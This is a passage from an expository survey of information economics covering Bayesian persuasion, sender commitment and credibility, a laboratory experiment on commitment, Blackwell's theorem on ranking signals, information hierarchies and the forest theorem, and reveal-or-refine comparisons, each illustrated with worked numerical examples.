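The firm always gets the recommendation to invest in the good state and gets it 55 percent of the time in the bad state, for a total probability of 0.775. This is the best possible, because by the splitting lemma a belief of 0.645 or more can occur with probability at most μ0/q = 0.5/0.645 = 0.775.

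| Signal | Probability of investment | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The 0.7 source | 0.5 | 0.0425 |
| Full revelation | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Government's best signal | 0.775 | 0 |

The government's signal is informative but worth nothing to the firm, because its gain of 0.55 in half of all cases exactly offsets its loss of 1 in another 27.5 percent. This follows from two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow find in optimal signals generally. First, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. Here, moving any good-state probability from the "do not invest" cell to the other cell would produce more investment and make the recommendation more convincing. Second, when she takes an action the sender likes better, she is usually just indifferent, because if she strictly preferred it, he could add more bad-state cases to the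 recommendation. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks a defendant guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Although the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, she convicts 60 percent.

The result changes little if the government removes the firm's indifference. If the government stopped at 0.54 instead of 0.55 in the bad state, the firm's belief would be about 0.649, it would strictly prefer to invest, and investment would still have probability 0.77. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, drop the assumption about ties and also model the sender's own incentives in choosing a signal. They show that in finite models the sender still gets exactly his persuasion value if every action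 that is best for the receiver at some belief is the only best action at some other belief. The investment problem satisfies this condition, as do almost all finite models.

Bergemann and Morris also describe every outcome a government could achieve here, whatever its goals. An outcome is a pair of investment probabilities, one for each state. The possible pairs form a triangle whose corners correspond to no information, full revelation and the signal above. Because the government's expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, one of the corners is always optimal. A government that gained when the firm invested in the good state and lost when it invested in the bad state would fully reveal the state.

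Information the firm already has can limit how much the government can influence it. Suppose the firm sees a reading from a source with accuracy 0.7, and the government sees the same reading and can adapt its signal to it. After a good reading, the firm invests without any persuasion. After a bad one, its belief is 0.3, and the government can get it to invest with probability 0.3 × 1.55 = 0.465. The overall probability of investment is about 0.73. It falls to about 0.58 if the source has accuracy 0.9. If the source has accuracy 0.6, the probability stays at 0.775, the same as with no source, because the reading alone would not change the firm's decision.

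### Why a receiver who knows the design still responds

The firm invests even though it knows the signal and the government's motive. Over 1,000 similar projects, it would see about 775 recommendations to invest, 500 for good projects and 275 for bad ones. Its belief of 0.645 that a recommended project is good already accounts for the bad ones, so discounting the recommendation further would be a mistake. The government has told the firm nothing false.

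The government gains because the firm's action is not proportional to its belief. The firm's average belief must stay at 0.5. But lowering the belief from 0.5 to 0 doesn't change the firm's decision, since it wasn't going to invest at 0.5 either, while raising it to 0.645 makes the firm invest. The government therefore concentrates its bad news in as few cases as possible and makes the good news in the remaining cases just strong enough for the firm to invest.

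A firm could do better if it were able to commit in advance to act only on full disclosure, but once the recommendation arrives, it has no reason to carry out that threat. Investigating is a more practical defense. Kamenica describes work by Matyskova on receivers who can buy more information after seeing the sender's signal. The sender can always choose a signal that leaves the receiver with no wish to buy more, but the receiver's option to buy can only hurt the sender.

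In the investment problem, suppose that a perfect audit costs the firm 0.1. At a belief of 0.645, auditing is worthwhile because investing without an audit earns nothing on average, while an audit would let the firm invest only in the good state. To get investment without an audit, the government must raise the firm's belief to 0.9, where the expected loss from a bad project is no more than the price of the audit. The firm then invests with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. It never pays for an audit, and its expected payoff rises from 0 to about 0.22, more than the 0.175 it would earn by auditing without a signal from the government.

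### The objection that a sender could misreport

The sender chooses his signal before the state is drawn, and he may regret the choice afterward. When the project is bad and the signal produces "do not invest", the government would rather report "invest". If nothing prevents it, it will always report "invest", and the firm, knowing this, will learn nothing and not invest. Using different messages doesn't help, because if some message led the firm to invest, the government would always send it, and the firm's belief would stay at 0.5. Without commitment, and with messages that are free to send and cannot be verified, the probability of investment falls from 0.775 to 0.

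Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that senders often cannot misreport, because the law or the setting prevents it. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and the prosecutor would willingly disclose evidence against the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enroll anyone. A soft drink company that runs a public taste test lets the audience see the result.

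In other cases the sender commits to a policy and there is no report to falsify. Kamenica describes a model by Lazear in which police patrol some of the miles of a road. Suppose they patrol 10 percent of the miles, and drivers obey the speed limit wherever they think the chance of a patrol is at least 20 percent. If the police choose miles at random every day, everyone speeds everywhere. If they always patrol the same miles, drivers obey only there. If they restrict their random patrols to a known half of the road, the chance of a patrol there is 20 percent, and drivers obey on all of that half. The signal here is how predictable the patrols are.

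Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can hide the realization but not falsify it gets the same outcomes as one who must report it. In the investment problem, a government would gain nothing by staying silent after "do not invest", because the firm would know that the government would have published a favorable realization. This result depends on the sender seeing only the realization. If the government learned the state itself and could prove it, it would do so whenever the project was good. The firm would then infer from silence that the project was bad, and the probability of investment would be 0.5.

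The sender also would not want to gather and publish more information after seeing the realization of his best signal, since any gain from doing so would already be part of that signal. He might still want to run further studies in secret and publish only the favorable ones. This temptation arises when the best signal leaves the receiver uncertain after bad news, as in one of the examples below. It does not arise in the investment problem, because after "do not invest" the firm is certain that the project is bad and no further study can change its mind. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the sender cannot commit at all, their solution is still an upper bound on his payoff, since no other form of communication can give him more.

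### Partial commitment

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender whose commitment holds only some of the time. He announces a reporting rule, which an institution such as a central bank carries out with probability χ. Otherwise the sender learns the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver sees the message but doesn't know whether it came from the institution or the sender.

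In the investment problem, a government that can choose the message will always choose "invest". The official rule can make up for this by recommending investment less often in the bad state. The firm will follow the recommendation as long as it occurs in at most 55 percent of bad cases overall. If χ is 0.8, interference alone produces the recommendation in 20 percent of bad cases. An official rule that recommends investment in about 44 percent of the remaining bad cases brings the total to 55 percent, so the government loses nothing. This works until χ falls to 0.45, where the official rule must reveal the state completely. Below that, interference produces too many false recommendations, so the firm ignores them all and the probability of investment drops from 0.775 to 0. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a sudden collapse of this kind occurs, at some prior and some level of credibility,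 whenever a sender with full commitment could gain from persuasion. A collapse right at full credibility is possible only in exceptional cases.

Weaker commitment can even help the receiver. In their main example, a firm can invest 0, 1 or 2 units in a country whose economy is good or bad with equal probability. It invests 2 if its belief in a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it is below 1/4, and 1 in between. With full commitment the country's leader splits the firm's belief into 1/4 and 3/4, which gives average investment of 3/2 and leaves the firm no better off than with no report. At a credibility of 2/3, the leader's best choice is a fully revealing official report. Average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Below 2/3, the leader can get only the single unit that the firm would invest anyway. (This is also an example where secret studies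 would tempt the sender. At a belief of 1/4 the firm still has doubts, and a selectively published second study might raise its belief to 3/4.)

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, weaken commitment in another way. Outsiders often cannot check how a sender arrives at his messages, but they can see how often he sends each one, as when universities publish their grade distributions. Lin and Liu call a signal credible if, given how the receiver responds, the sender cannot gain by changing which states lead to which messages while keeping the frequency of each message the same.

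Lin and Liu compare a used-car seller with a school. In both cases 30 percent of the items are high quality, and the receiver accepts an item if the probability of high quality is at least one half. If they could commit to a policy, both senders would pass every high-quality item and 3/7 of the low-quality ones, for a pass rate of 60 percent. The seller gets 2 for any car she sells, 1 for a good car she keeps and 0 for a bad car she keeps, so with 100 cars this policy earns her 120. If she secretly fails all 30 good cars and passes 60 bad ones, the pass rate is unchanged but she earns 150. Buyers anticipate this, and Lin and Liu show that no credible policy sells any cars. The school gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. Making the same swap would reduce its payoff from 90 to 60, so its promise is credible without enforcement.

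In general, a policy is credible if no sequence of swaps of actions between states can raise the sender's total payoff. A sender who cares only about the receiver's action always meets this condition, so every policy is credible for the government in the investment problem. It recommends 775 of 1,000 projects and does not care which ones. But this credibility depends on the government's indifference. If it slightly preferred to see bad projects funded, perhaps to support failing regions, it would swap good projects for bad ones and the firm would ignore its recommendations. The argument also requires many cases, because no one can check the frequency of a sender's reports if it reports only once.

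Reputation can replace commitment when the sender deals with many receivers over time. In *Persuasion for the long run*, each receiver sees some record of the sender's past accuracy. If the record shows every past case, persuasion often requires punishments that lower payoffs along the way, even when receivers can monitor accuracy perfectly. If it shows only coarse summary statistics, as on many websites, the sender can achieve the full-commitment outcome without these losses.

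### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested whether people use commitment when they have it. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates for 24 sessions. Each student played 25 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new random partner each time. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its color, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose how often to send each message for each color, and the receiver saw this choice. The sender then learned the color and could secretly revise the choice. The original choice determined the message with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the treatment.

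In half the treatments the sender could send any message. In the other half he could report the true color or send a neutral message, but not report the wrong color. When messages are unverifiable, as in the first half, more commitment should increase the information the sender transmits, because without commitment his messages are uninformative. When messages are verifiable, more commitment should reduce the information, because a sender without commitment reveals everything and one with commitment can promise to withhold some of it. With full commitment, the two rules should produce the same result.

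Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make from the sender's messages. The table gives the predicted and observed averages over the last ten rounds.

| Probability that the first choice counts | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
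| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both trends go in the predicted direction. Individual senders also changed their behavior between the two stages. With unverifiable messages and a probability of 0.8, the correlation was 0.43 for their public choices and 0.02 for their secret revisions. Receivers paid more attention to the sender's public choice when it was more likely to count.

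The sizes differ from the predictions, though, and theory predicts no gap under full commitment between unverifiable messages (0.34) and verifiable ones (0.77). Receivers did not update exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that senders who responded optimally to the receivers' actual behavior would have produced 0.60 and 0.75. That explains about a third of the gap but makes the unverifiable result harder to account for. They attribute much of the rest to "commitment blindness". In the treatments with a probability of 0.8, about 30 percent of senders' strategies with unverifiable messages and 33 percent with verifiable ones were those of a sender with no commitment, who always says "red" when he can and tells the truth when he cannot lie. Another 46 percent of strategies in the unverifiable treatment were close to the theoretical optimum, compared with 23 percent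 in the verifiable one.

The sliders may have been part of the difficulty. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Nguyen in which senders chose from a short list of strategies, and a large fraction chose optimally given how receivers behaved. In all of these experiments, the software enforced the sender's promise, so they are evidence about whether people can exploit commitment. How often a prosecutor, a school or a ministry can make a binding promise depends on the institution.

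## More accurate information and knowing everything another agent knows

A government that persuades one firm needs to consider only the posteriors its signal produces. With several agents, it also matters whether one of them knows what another has seen, so "better informed" can mean either having more accurate information or knowing everything another agent knows. Suppose L and R are equally likely, a manager sees a reading that is correct with probability 0.9, and an analyst sees one that is correct with probability 0.7.

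If the readings come from separate laboratories, the manager does not know what the analyst saw, and learning it could change her belief. After her own reading of l, she believes L with probability 0.9. If she then learned that the analyst had read r, her belief would fall to about 0.79. The analyst's reading might instead be a copy of the manager's in which a clerk switches l and r one time in four. It would be correct with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, which is again 0.7. If the clerk also shows the manager what he sent the analyst, she knows everything the analyst knows, as well as her own reading.

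Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022), in *Information Hierarchies*, distinguish two ways in which agent A can be better informed than agent B. A can have more accurate information about the state, which is a relation between experiments, or A can observe everything B observes plus something else, which is a relation between signals called refinement. The manager's experiment is the same in both stories, and so is the analyst's, but the manager's signal refines the analyst's only in the story with the clerk.

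### Blackwell's theorem

Accuracy is easy to compare when two sources have the same symmetrical form, as here. Blackwell's theorem covers sources of any form. For two experiments P and Q, the following statements are equivalent:

- In every decision problem, an agent who observes P can do at least as well as one who observes Q.
- Q is a garbling of P. That is, someone who sees the realization of P, but not the state, can reproduce Q by adding noise.
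- The posteriors from P are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors from Q. That is, one can turn Q's distribution of posteriors into P's by replacing each belief with a lottery over beliefs that average to it.

*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives the theorem in this form. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) adds two more equivalent statements. First, for any set of actions, an observer of P can achieve every combination of action probabilities across states that an observer of Q can. Second, every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under P as under Q.

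In symbols, Q is a garbling of P if there are probabilities g(t | s), which add up to one over t for each s, such that

q(t | ω) = Σs g(t | s) p(s | ω) for every state ω and every realization t.

The probabilities g must not depend on the state. In a numerical example from Green and Stokey, the original source yields y1 or y2. The garbling turns y1 into z1 with probability 0.2 and into z2 with probability 0.8, and turns y2 into z1 with probability 0.9 and into z2 with probability 0.1. In state L, y1 has likelihood 0.6 and y2 has likelihood 0.4, so z1 has likelihood 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. The table gives all the likelihoods, and the posteriors when the states have equal prior probabilities.

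| | y1 | y2 | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in state L | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Likelihood in state R | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Posterior on L | 0.667 | 0.364 | 0.410 | 0.627 |

A garbling cannot be more valuable than the original signal, because an agent who observes y1 or y2 can add the noise herself and then act as an observer of z1 or z2 would. In each state she then takes each action with the same probability as that observer, so her expected payoff is the same. She may do better by not adding the noise.

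A garbling also brings posteriors closer together. If an agent sees z1, it came from y1 with probability 2/13 and from y2 with probability 11/13. The noise doesn't depend on the state, so her belief is the average of the beliefs she would have held after y1 and y2, weighted by these probabilities, which is 2/13 × 0.667 + 11/13 × 0.364 = 0.410. The same calculation for z2 gives 0.627. Since every posterior from the garbled source is an average of posteriors from the original source, the original posteriors are a spread of the garbled ones.

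A decision maker's highest expected payoff is convex in her belief, as is that of a sender who shares the receiver's utility function, so more spread-out posteriors are worth more to her. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a belief with a lottery over beliefs that averages to it can only raise the average of a convex function. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) uses this argument for two states and adds that the inequality reverses for concave functions. The firm with an investment threshold of 0.645 gains 0.015 on average from the original source because it invests after y1. The garbled source is worth nothing to the firm because it never moves the firm's belief above 0.627.

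The remaining step, from value back to garbling, is the hardest. Suppose Q is not a garbling of P, and consider a decision problem with one action for each realization of Q. Each way of garbling P gives a table with the probability of every action in every state. The set of these tables is closed, and it is convex because a mixture of two garblings is a garbling. Q's table of likelihoods lies outside the set, so a plane separates it from the set. The coefficients of the plane, each divided by the prior probability of its state, can serve as payoffs for the actions. With these payoffs, an agent who observes Q and takes the action matching the realization she sees earns strictly more than an observer of P can with any strategy. Therefore, if P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem, Q must be a garbling of P. The textbook's proof follows a version of this argument by de Oliveira.

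### Sources that the theorem does not rank

Many pairs of sources are not ranked. Suppose a screening test always yields l in state L and yields r in one third of cases in state R. With equally likely states, it leads to a belief in L of 0 with probability 1/6 and of 0.6 with probability 5/6. The test is worthless to the investing firm, whose threshold is 0.645, while the 0.7 source is worth 0.0425 to it. A second firm gains 1 from investing in state L and loses only 0.25 in state R, so it invests whenever its belief in L is at least 0.2. The 0.7 source is worthless to this firm because it never moves the firm's belief below 0.3. The screening test saves the firm a loss of 0.25 one time in six, which is worth about 0.042. Since each source is worth more than the other to one of the firms, neither is Blackwell more informative.

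With two states, it is enough to compare what the two sources are worth to a firm like these at every possible threshold. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, cites a result of de Oliveira and coauthors that every decision problem with two states breaks down into problems with two actions. This fails with three or more states, where one source can be at least as valuable as another in every problem with two actions without being Blackwell more informative. Chen studies this weaker ranking, partly because of two complaints Jewitt made about Blackwell's order. It fails to rank some pairs of sources that people would intuitively rank, and it is hard to check with many states, especially when a source has infinitely many realizations. For sources with finitely many realizations, Green and Stokey show that checking means solving a system of linear inequalities for the garbling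 probabilities.

The ranking does not depend on the prior, as long as the prior puts positive probability on every state. Blackwell's original definition covered all decision problems and all priors, but Green and Stokey note that his theorem gives the same order for any fixed prior of this kind.

### From more accurate to finer

If one signal refines another, it is also Blackwell more informative. Each cell of the finer signal lies inside exactly one cell of the coarser signal, so mapping each finer cell to the coarser cell that contains it is a garbling that adds no noise.

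An agent with more accurate information may not know everything another agent knows. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with a two-cell signal that reveals the state and a ten-cell signal that is useless. It can also happen when the less accurate source is useful, as with the manager and the analyst who rely on separate laboratories.

Blackwell's order therefore does not establish that A knows what B knows. Green and Stokey proved that it does establish that A *could* know it. For any two experiments with one Blackwell more informative than the other, there is a space with two partitions that represent them, and the partition for the more informative experiment refines the other. They call such a pair imbeddable. To construct the space, they take all pairs of a realization of the original source and a realization of the garbled source. The likelihood of each pair is the likelihood of the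 original realization times the garbling probability. In their example, the space has four points:

| Point | Likelihood in state L | Likelihood in state R | Posterior on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (y1, z1) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.667 |
| (y1, z2) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.667 |
| (y2, z1) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.364 |
| (y2, z2) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.364 |

The partition for the original source has four cells, each with one point. The partition for the garbled source has two cells:

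{(y1, z1), (y2, z1)} and {(y1, z2), (y2, z2)}.

Adding up the likelihoods in the first of these cells gives 0.48 in state L and 0.69 in state R, as it should. The four-cell partition refines the two-cell one, since an observer with the four-cell partition sees both the original reading and its noisy version. The noise carries no information about the state, so her posterior is 0.667 or 0.364, with the same probabilities as for someone who sees only y1 or y2.

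The extra cells are necessary. A partition with the two cells "y1" and "y2" represents the original source just as well, but it does not refine the garbled partition, because someone who knows only that y1 occurred cannot tell whether z1 or z2 did. Green and Stokey show that three cells are not enough either. Every cell of the finer partition must lead to a belief of 0.667 or 0.364, but the cell for z1 leads to 0.410 and the cell for z2 to 0.627, so both must be split.

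Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a version of this result for the rich signal space. Given any signal and any more informative experiment, one can split the signal's cells so that the resulting signal induces that experiment. For example, if z1 is the cell L × [0, 0.48] ∪ R × [0, 0.69], one can cut its slice in state L into lengths of 0.12 and 0.36, and its slice in state R into 0.06 and 0.63. However, merging a signal's cells cannot always produce a given less informative experiment. A signal with the two cells y1 and y2 has only one proper coarsening, the single-cell signal, so no coarsening of it has the likelihoods of the garbled source.

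Green and Stokey recommend their theorem for use in proofs. If a claim holds for every pair of partitions in which one refines the other, it holds for every pair of experiments that Blackwell's order ranks. This inference is valid if the claim concerns only what each source reveals about the state. A claim about what one agent knows of another's belief does not carry over, because the manager and the analyst may use separate laboratories.

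### Chains, trees and the diamond

The embedding theorem covers two agents. Brooks and colleagues asked whether it extends to a whole group. Can a theorist always find signals that induce a given collection of experiments such that, whenever one experiment is Blackwell more informative than another, its signal refines the other's?

When the experiments form a chain, each more informative than the next, the theorist can choose signals so that each agent knows everything the less informed agents know. The theorist picks any signal for the least informed agent, splits its cells to get the signal for the agent above, and repeats this up the chain. Brooks and colleagues note that a theorem Strassen proved in 1965 already implies this result.

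Trees are harder. Suppose a director ranks above an auditor and a manager, who are not ranked against each other, and the manager ranks above an analyst. The theorist can start with the auditor's signal and split its cells to get the director's signal. The next step is down to the manager, but the director's signal may have no coarsening that induces the manager's experiment.

The clerk from the opening example solves this problem. If the director has a two-cell signal of accuracy 0.9, no coarsening of it has accuracy 0.7. But the clerk can take the director's reading, switch it one time in four regardless of the state, and show the result to both the manager and the director. The director's beliefs do not change, because the switching is unrelated to the state, but her signal now refines the manager's. When the theorist adds the analyst, the clerk garbles the manager's reading and shows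 the result to both the manager and the director. The garbling probabilities must depend only on the manager's reading, so that nobody's beliefs change. Brooks and colleagues prove that such a construction is always possible.

The method fails when an agent has to fit below two others at once. In this example, an executive oversees a sales manager and a finance manager, who both oversee the same analyst. The numbers, but not the job titles, come from Brooks and colleagues. States L and R are equally likely, and each entry is a possible belief in L, with its probability in brackets.

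| Agent | Beliefs in L |
|---|---|
| Executive | 0 (3/8), 1/2 (1/4), 1 (3/8) |
| Sales manager | 1/6 (1/2), 1/3 (1/8), 1 (3/8) |
| Finance manager | 0 (3/8), 2/3 (1/8), 5/6 (1/2) |
| Analyst | 1/6 (1/2), 5/6 (1/2) |

Each manager's beliefs are a mean-preserving spread of the analyst's. The sales manager's beliefs, for example, are the analyst's with 5/6 replaced by a lottery that gives 1/3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. The executive's beliefs are a spread of each manager's. Brooks and colleagues call this arrangement a diamond because there are two routes from the top to the bottom.

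Now suppose that everyone also knows whatever the people below them know. Then, given what a subordinate knows, the superior's belief must on average equal the subordinate's. When the analyst's belief is 1/6, the sales manager's beliefs must average 1/6. None of her possible beliefs is lower than that, so her belief in these cases is always 1/6, and she is not certain of L. The executive must be certain of L whenever the sales manager is. Since each of them is certain of L with probability 3/8, the executive is never certain of L without the sales manager. The executive is therefore never certain of L when the analyst's belief is 1/6.

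Reasoning through the finance manager shows instead that the executive must sometimes be certain of L. When the analyst's belief is 5/6, so is the finance manager's, because none of his possible beliefs is higher. This accounts for all of the probability with which he believes 5/6, so when the analyst's belief is 1/6, his must be 0 or 2/3. For these to average 1/6, his belief must be 2/3 a quarter of the time. When he believes 2/3, the executive's belief must average 2/3. Her possible beliefs are 0, 1/2 and 1, so her belief must sometimes be 1. This contradicts the earlier conclusion, so no such signals exist.

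Either route alone would be possible, because each is a chain. The executive's experiment is more informative than everyone else's, but she cannot know everything the others know if they also know everything the analyst knows.

### The forest theorem

Brooks and colleagues define an information hierarchy as a finite set of agents with a partial order. They draw a line between two agents when one ranks above the other with nobody in between. The graph is a forest if there is at most one path between any two agents, where a path may go up or down. A hierarchy is universally constructible if suitable signals exist for every set of states, every prior and every assignment of experiments in which higher agents are Blackwell more informed. The signals must induce those experiments, and higher agents' signals must refine lower agents' signals. They prove that a hierarchy is universally constructible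 if and only if its graph is a forest.

In a forest, the theorist can add the agents in an order that connects each new agent directly to at most one agent already present. The theorist splits cells if the new agent is above that agent and uses the clerk if the new agent is below.

For the converse, Brooks and colleagues prove that every graph that is not a forest contains one of two patterns. One is a loop like the diamond, in which separate routes lead from one agent down to another. The other is a crown, in which two superiors oversee the same two subordinates. In the counterexample for the crown, each subordinate learns nothing half the time. One superior's experiment is possible only if the subordinates always learn nothing on the same occasions, and the other's only if they never learn nothing on the same occasion. Either counterexample extends to the rest of the hierarchy by giving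 full information to everyone else above someone in the pattern and no information to the remaining agents.

The crown counterexample needs at least three states. With two states, there is always a least informative experiment among those that are more informative than both subordinates' experiments. Adding an imaginary agent with that experiment, ranked above both subordinates and below both superiors, turns the graph into a forest, so the required signals exist. With two states, then, a forest is sufficient but not necessary. The diamond still fails, and Brooks and colleagues leave the exact condition open.

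The theorem concerns what is possible for every assignment of experiments. Many particular assignments on a diamond work, such as one in which all four people see the same reading. According to Brooks and colleagues, nobody has characterized which assignments work in a hierarchy that is not a forest. They also prove that the theorem still holds if refinement is replaced by a weaker requirement, either that each superior knows her subordinates' beliefs or that her information makes theirs redundant.

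### Managers who see their subordinates' information

Brooks and colleagues apply the theorem to a company that decides how much to tell each employee about, for example, promotion prospects or the firm's overall performance. The company might also require that every manager have access to whatever her subordinates know. Telling everyone everything would satisfy any such rule, but Brooks and colleagues cite several studies in which this is not the best policy.

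If each employee has at most one direct superior, the graph is a forest. Suitable signals then exist for any experiments the company chooses, provided that people higher up are Blackwell more informed. If the company's goals depend only on how well informed each person is about the state, it can plan in terms of experiments and choose the signals later. The choice of signals matters even in a forest if its goals also depend on what employees know about each other.

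When two middle managers share an employee and report to the same executive, some plans that the company would like may be impossible. The company would then have to give someone more or less information than it intended, or relax the rule. By the forest theorem, removing any one of the four direct access rights in the diamond solves the problem, because the remaining graph has no loop. For instance, the finance manager could lose access to the analyst's information while the sales manager keeps it. Two managers who share one analyst but have no common superior do not have this problem, because their graph is already a forest.

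A company may also care about how information travels. Mathevet and Taneva (2022), in *Organized Information Transmission*, model horizontal and vertical transmission. They show that these families of information structures can achieve the best outcome available to any designer in games with two actions and strategic complementarities, where each player gains more from an action when others take it too.

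### Testing whether someone updates by Bayes' rule

The theorem also affects what an econometrician can infer from an agent's beliefs. Suppose the econometrician knows how often the agent reaches each belief after seeing any subset of several sources, but not how the sources work. If the agent is Bayesian, her average belief must be the same for every subset, and her beliefs must be more spread out when she sees more sources.

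Data that meet both conditions are always consistent with Bayesian updating when there are two sources, but not always when there are three. The set of all three sources ranks above the pair of sources 1 and 2 and above the pair of sources 1 and 3, and both pairs rank above source 1 alone. These four sets form a diamond, so some data satisfy both conditions even though no Bayesian agent could produce them, whatever the sources are. An econometrician who checks only the two conditions could therefore mistake a non-Bayesian agent for a Bayesian one.

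## Comparing signals when an agent has other sources

Blackwell's theorem, which *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) extends to infinite sets of actions, ranks sources by their value to an agent who has no others, but few agents are in that position. In *Dynamic Signals*, Whitmeyer and Williams (2024) describe a reader choosing between a year of the *Financial Times* and a year of the *Wall Street Journal*, during which she will also hear from relatives and friends and watch cable television. The newspaper that would be more useful on its own may repeat what she hears elsewhere, while the other tells her things she would not otherwise learn.

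### A useless signal that beats an informative one

Let L and R be equally likely again, and let the signal β report only whether the noise x is below 0.5. Let ρ be the signal with the cells

L × [0, 0.5) ∪ R × [0.5, 1] and the rest.

Every cell of β and of ρ has length 0.5 in both states, so an agent who sees only one of them learns nothing about the state. An agent who sees both knows the state, because the first cell of ρ can occur only in state L if x is below 0.5 and only in state R otherwise.

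An agent with no other source should prefer the 0.7 source to β in any decision problem where the choice between them matters. But suppose she already has ρ. The table gives the overlaps between the 0.7 source and ρ.

| Readings | Length in state L | Length in state R | Posterior on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| l and the first cell of ρ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| l and the second cell of ρ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| r and the first cell of ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
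| r and the second cell of ρ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

She now learns the state only half the time and otherwise holds a belief of 0.4 or 0.6, whereas with β she would have learned it every time. Without other information, the investing firm, whose threshold is 0.645, would pay 0.0425 for the 0.7 source and nothing for β. If it already has ρ, it would pay 0.1375 for the 0.7 source and 0.275 for β.

The problem remains when the source is more accurate. Moving the cell boundaries to 0.99 in state L and 0.01 in state R raises the source's accuracy to 0.99. Together with ρ, it still reveals the state only half the time, and otherwise leaves the agent with a belief of 0.98 or 0.02.

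### Reveal or refine

In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks and colleagues show that signal A is at least as valuable as signal B to every agent, whatever her payoffs and whatever else she observes, if and only if every realization of A either reveals the state or lies inside a realization of B. They call this condition reveal-or-refine.

The condition is sufficient. Suppose two agents have the same payoffs and both see another signal C, but the first also sees A and the second also sees B. At any point (ω, x) where A's realization reveals the state, the first agent takes the best action for that state, and the second cannot do better. At any other point, A's realization lies inside a single realization of B, so the first agent knows what the second has seen and can take the same action. The first agent's payoff is therefore at least as high at every point of Ω × [0,1], and so also on average.

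To show that the condition is necessary, we need to find, for each A that violates it, an agent who prefers B. Suppose that some realization a of A is possible in at least two states and overlaps at least two realizations of B, ignoring overlaps of zero length. Then a contains part of one realization of B in some state ω1 and part of a different realization of B in another state ω2. If a's slice in some state meets two realizations of B, its slice in any other state where a is possible meets a realization that differs from at least one of them. If each slice meets only one realization of B, two of the slices must meet different ones, because a overlaps at least two in total.

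Let one cell of C consist of exactly these two pieces, and let C reveal the state everywhere else. The rich signal space contains such a C. An agent with B and C always knows the state, because B distinguishes the two pieces. An agent with A and C sometimes sees a together with that cell, and then she can't tell ω1 from ω2. If she has to bet on the state, she would rather have B than A.

In the example, the signal ρ puts L × [0.5, 0.7] and R × [0, 0.3], which lie on opposite sides of β's boundary, in the same cell l.

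Reveal-or-refine is weaker than refinement and stronger than Blackwell's order. A signal that always reveals the state meets the condition against every other signal, including those it does not refine. A signal can also meet the condition by revealing the state only some of the time. Suppose A reveals the state when x is below 0.5 and otherwise reports only that x is at least 0.5, while B reports whether x is below 0.25. When A reveals the state, its observer may not know what B would have shown, but she doesn't need to. When A does not reveal the state, she knows B would report that x is not below 0.25.

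The condition is hard to meet. A source that never reveals the state is robustly better than a report of a coin toss only if anyone who observes the source also learns how the coin landed. The manager whose laboratory is right 90 percent of the time is not robustly better informed than the analyst whose separate laboratory is right 70 percent of the time, because some third source would make the analyst's reading more useful than the manager's.

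### Other ways of ranking signals

Brooks and colleagues also study three other comparisons. Signal A is sufficient for signal B if B adds no information about the state once A is known. A martingale-dominates B if someone who has seen only B expects A's observer to hold, on average, the same belief as her own. Lehmann's order is weaker than Blackwell's and compares signals for decisions in which higher states call for higher actions.

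Sufficiency implies martingale dominance, which implies being Blackwell more informative, but neither implication can be reversed. The 0.7 source, for example, is Blackwell more informative than β but does not martingale-dominate it. Someone who learns from β that x is below 0.5 still gives L a probability of 0.5. She knows that the 0.7 source yields l in 80 percent of these cases, so she expects its observer's belief to average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, rather than the 0.5 that martingale dominance requires. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* similarly cautions in one of its proofs that the beliefs from a sequence of more and more informative signals form a martingale only if each signal is sufficient for the one before.

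Brooks and colleagues found that these distinctions disappear when the comparison must hold whatever other source the agent has. If A together with C is sufficient for B together with C, for every C, then A must meet the reveal-or-refine condition. The same is true if martingale dominance or Lehmann's order replaces sufficiency. The signal C constructed above suggests why, since B together with C reveals the state, A together with C does not, and no sensible ranking puts partial information above full information.

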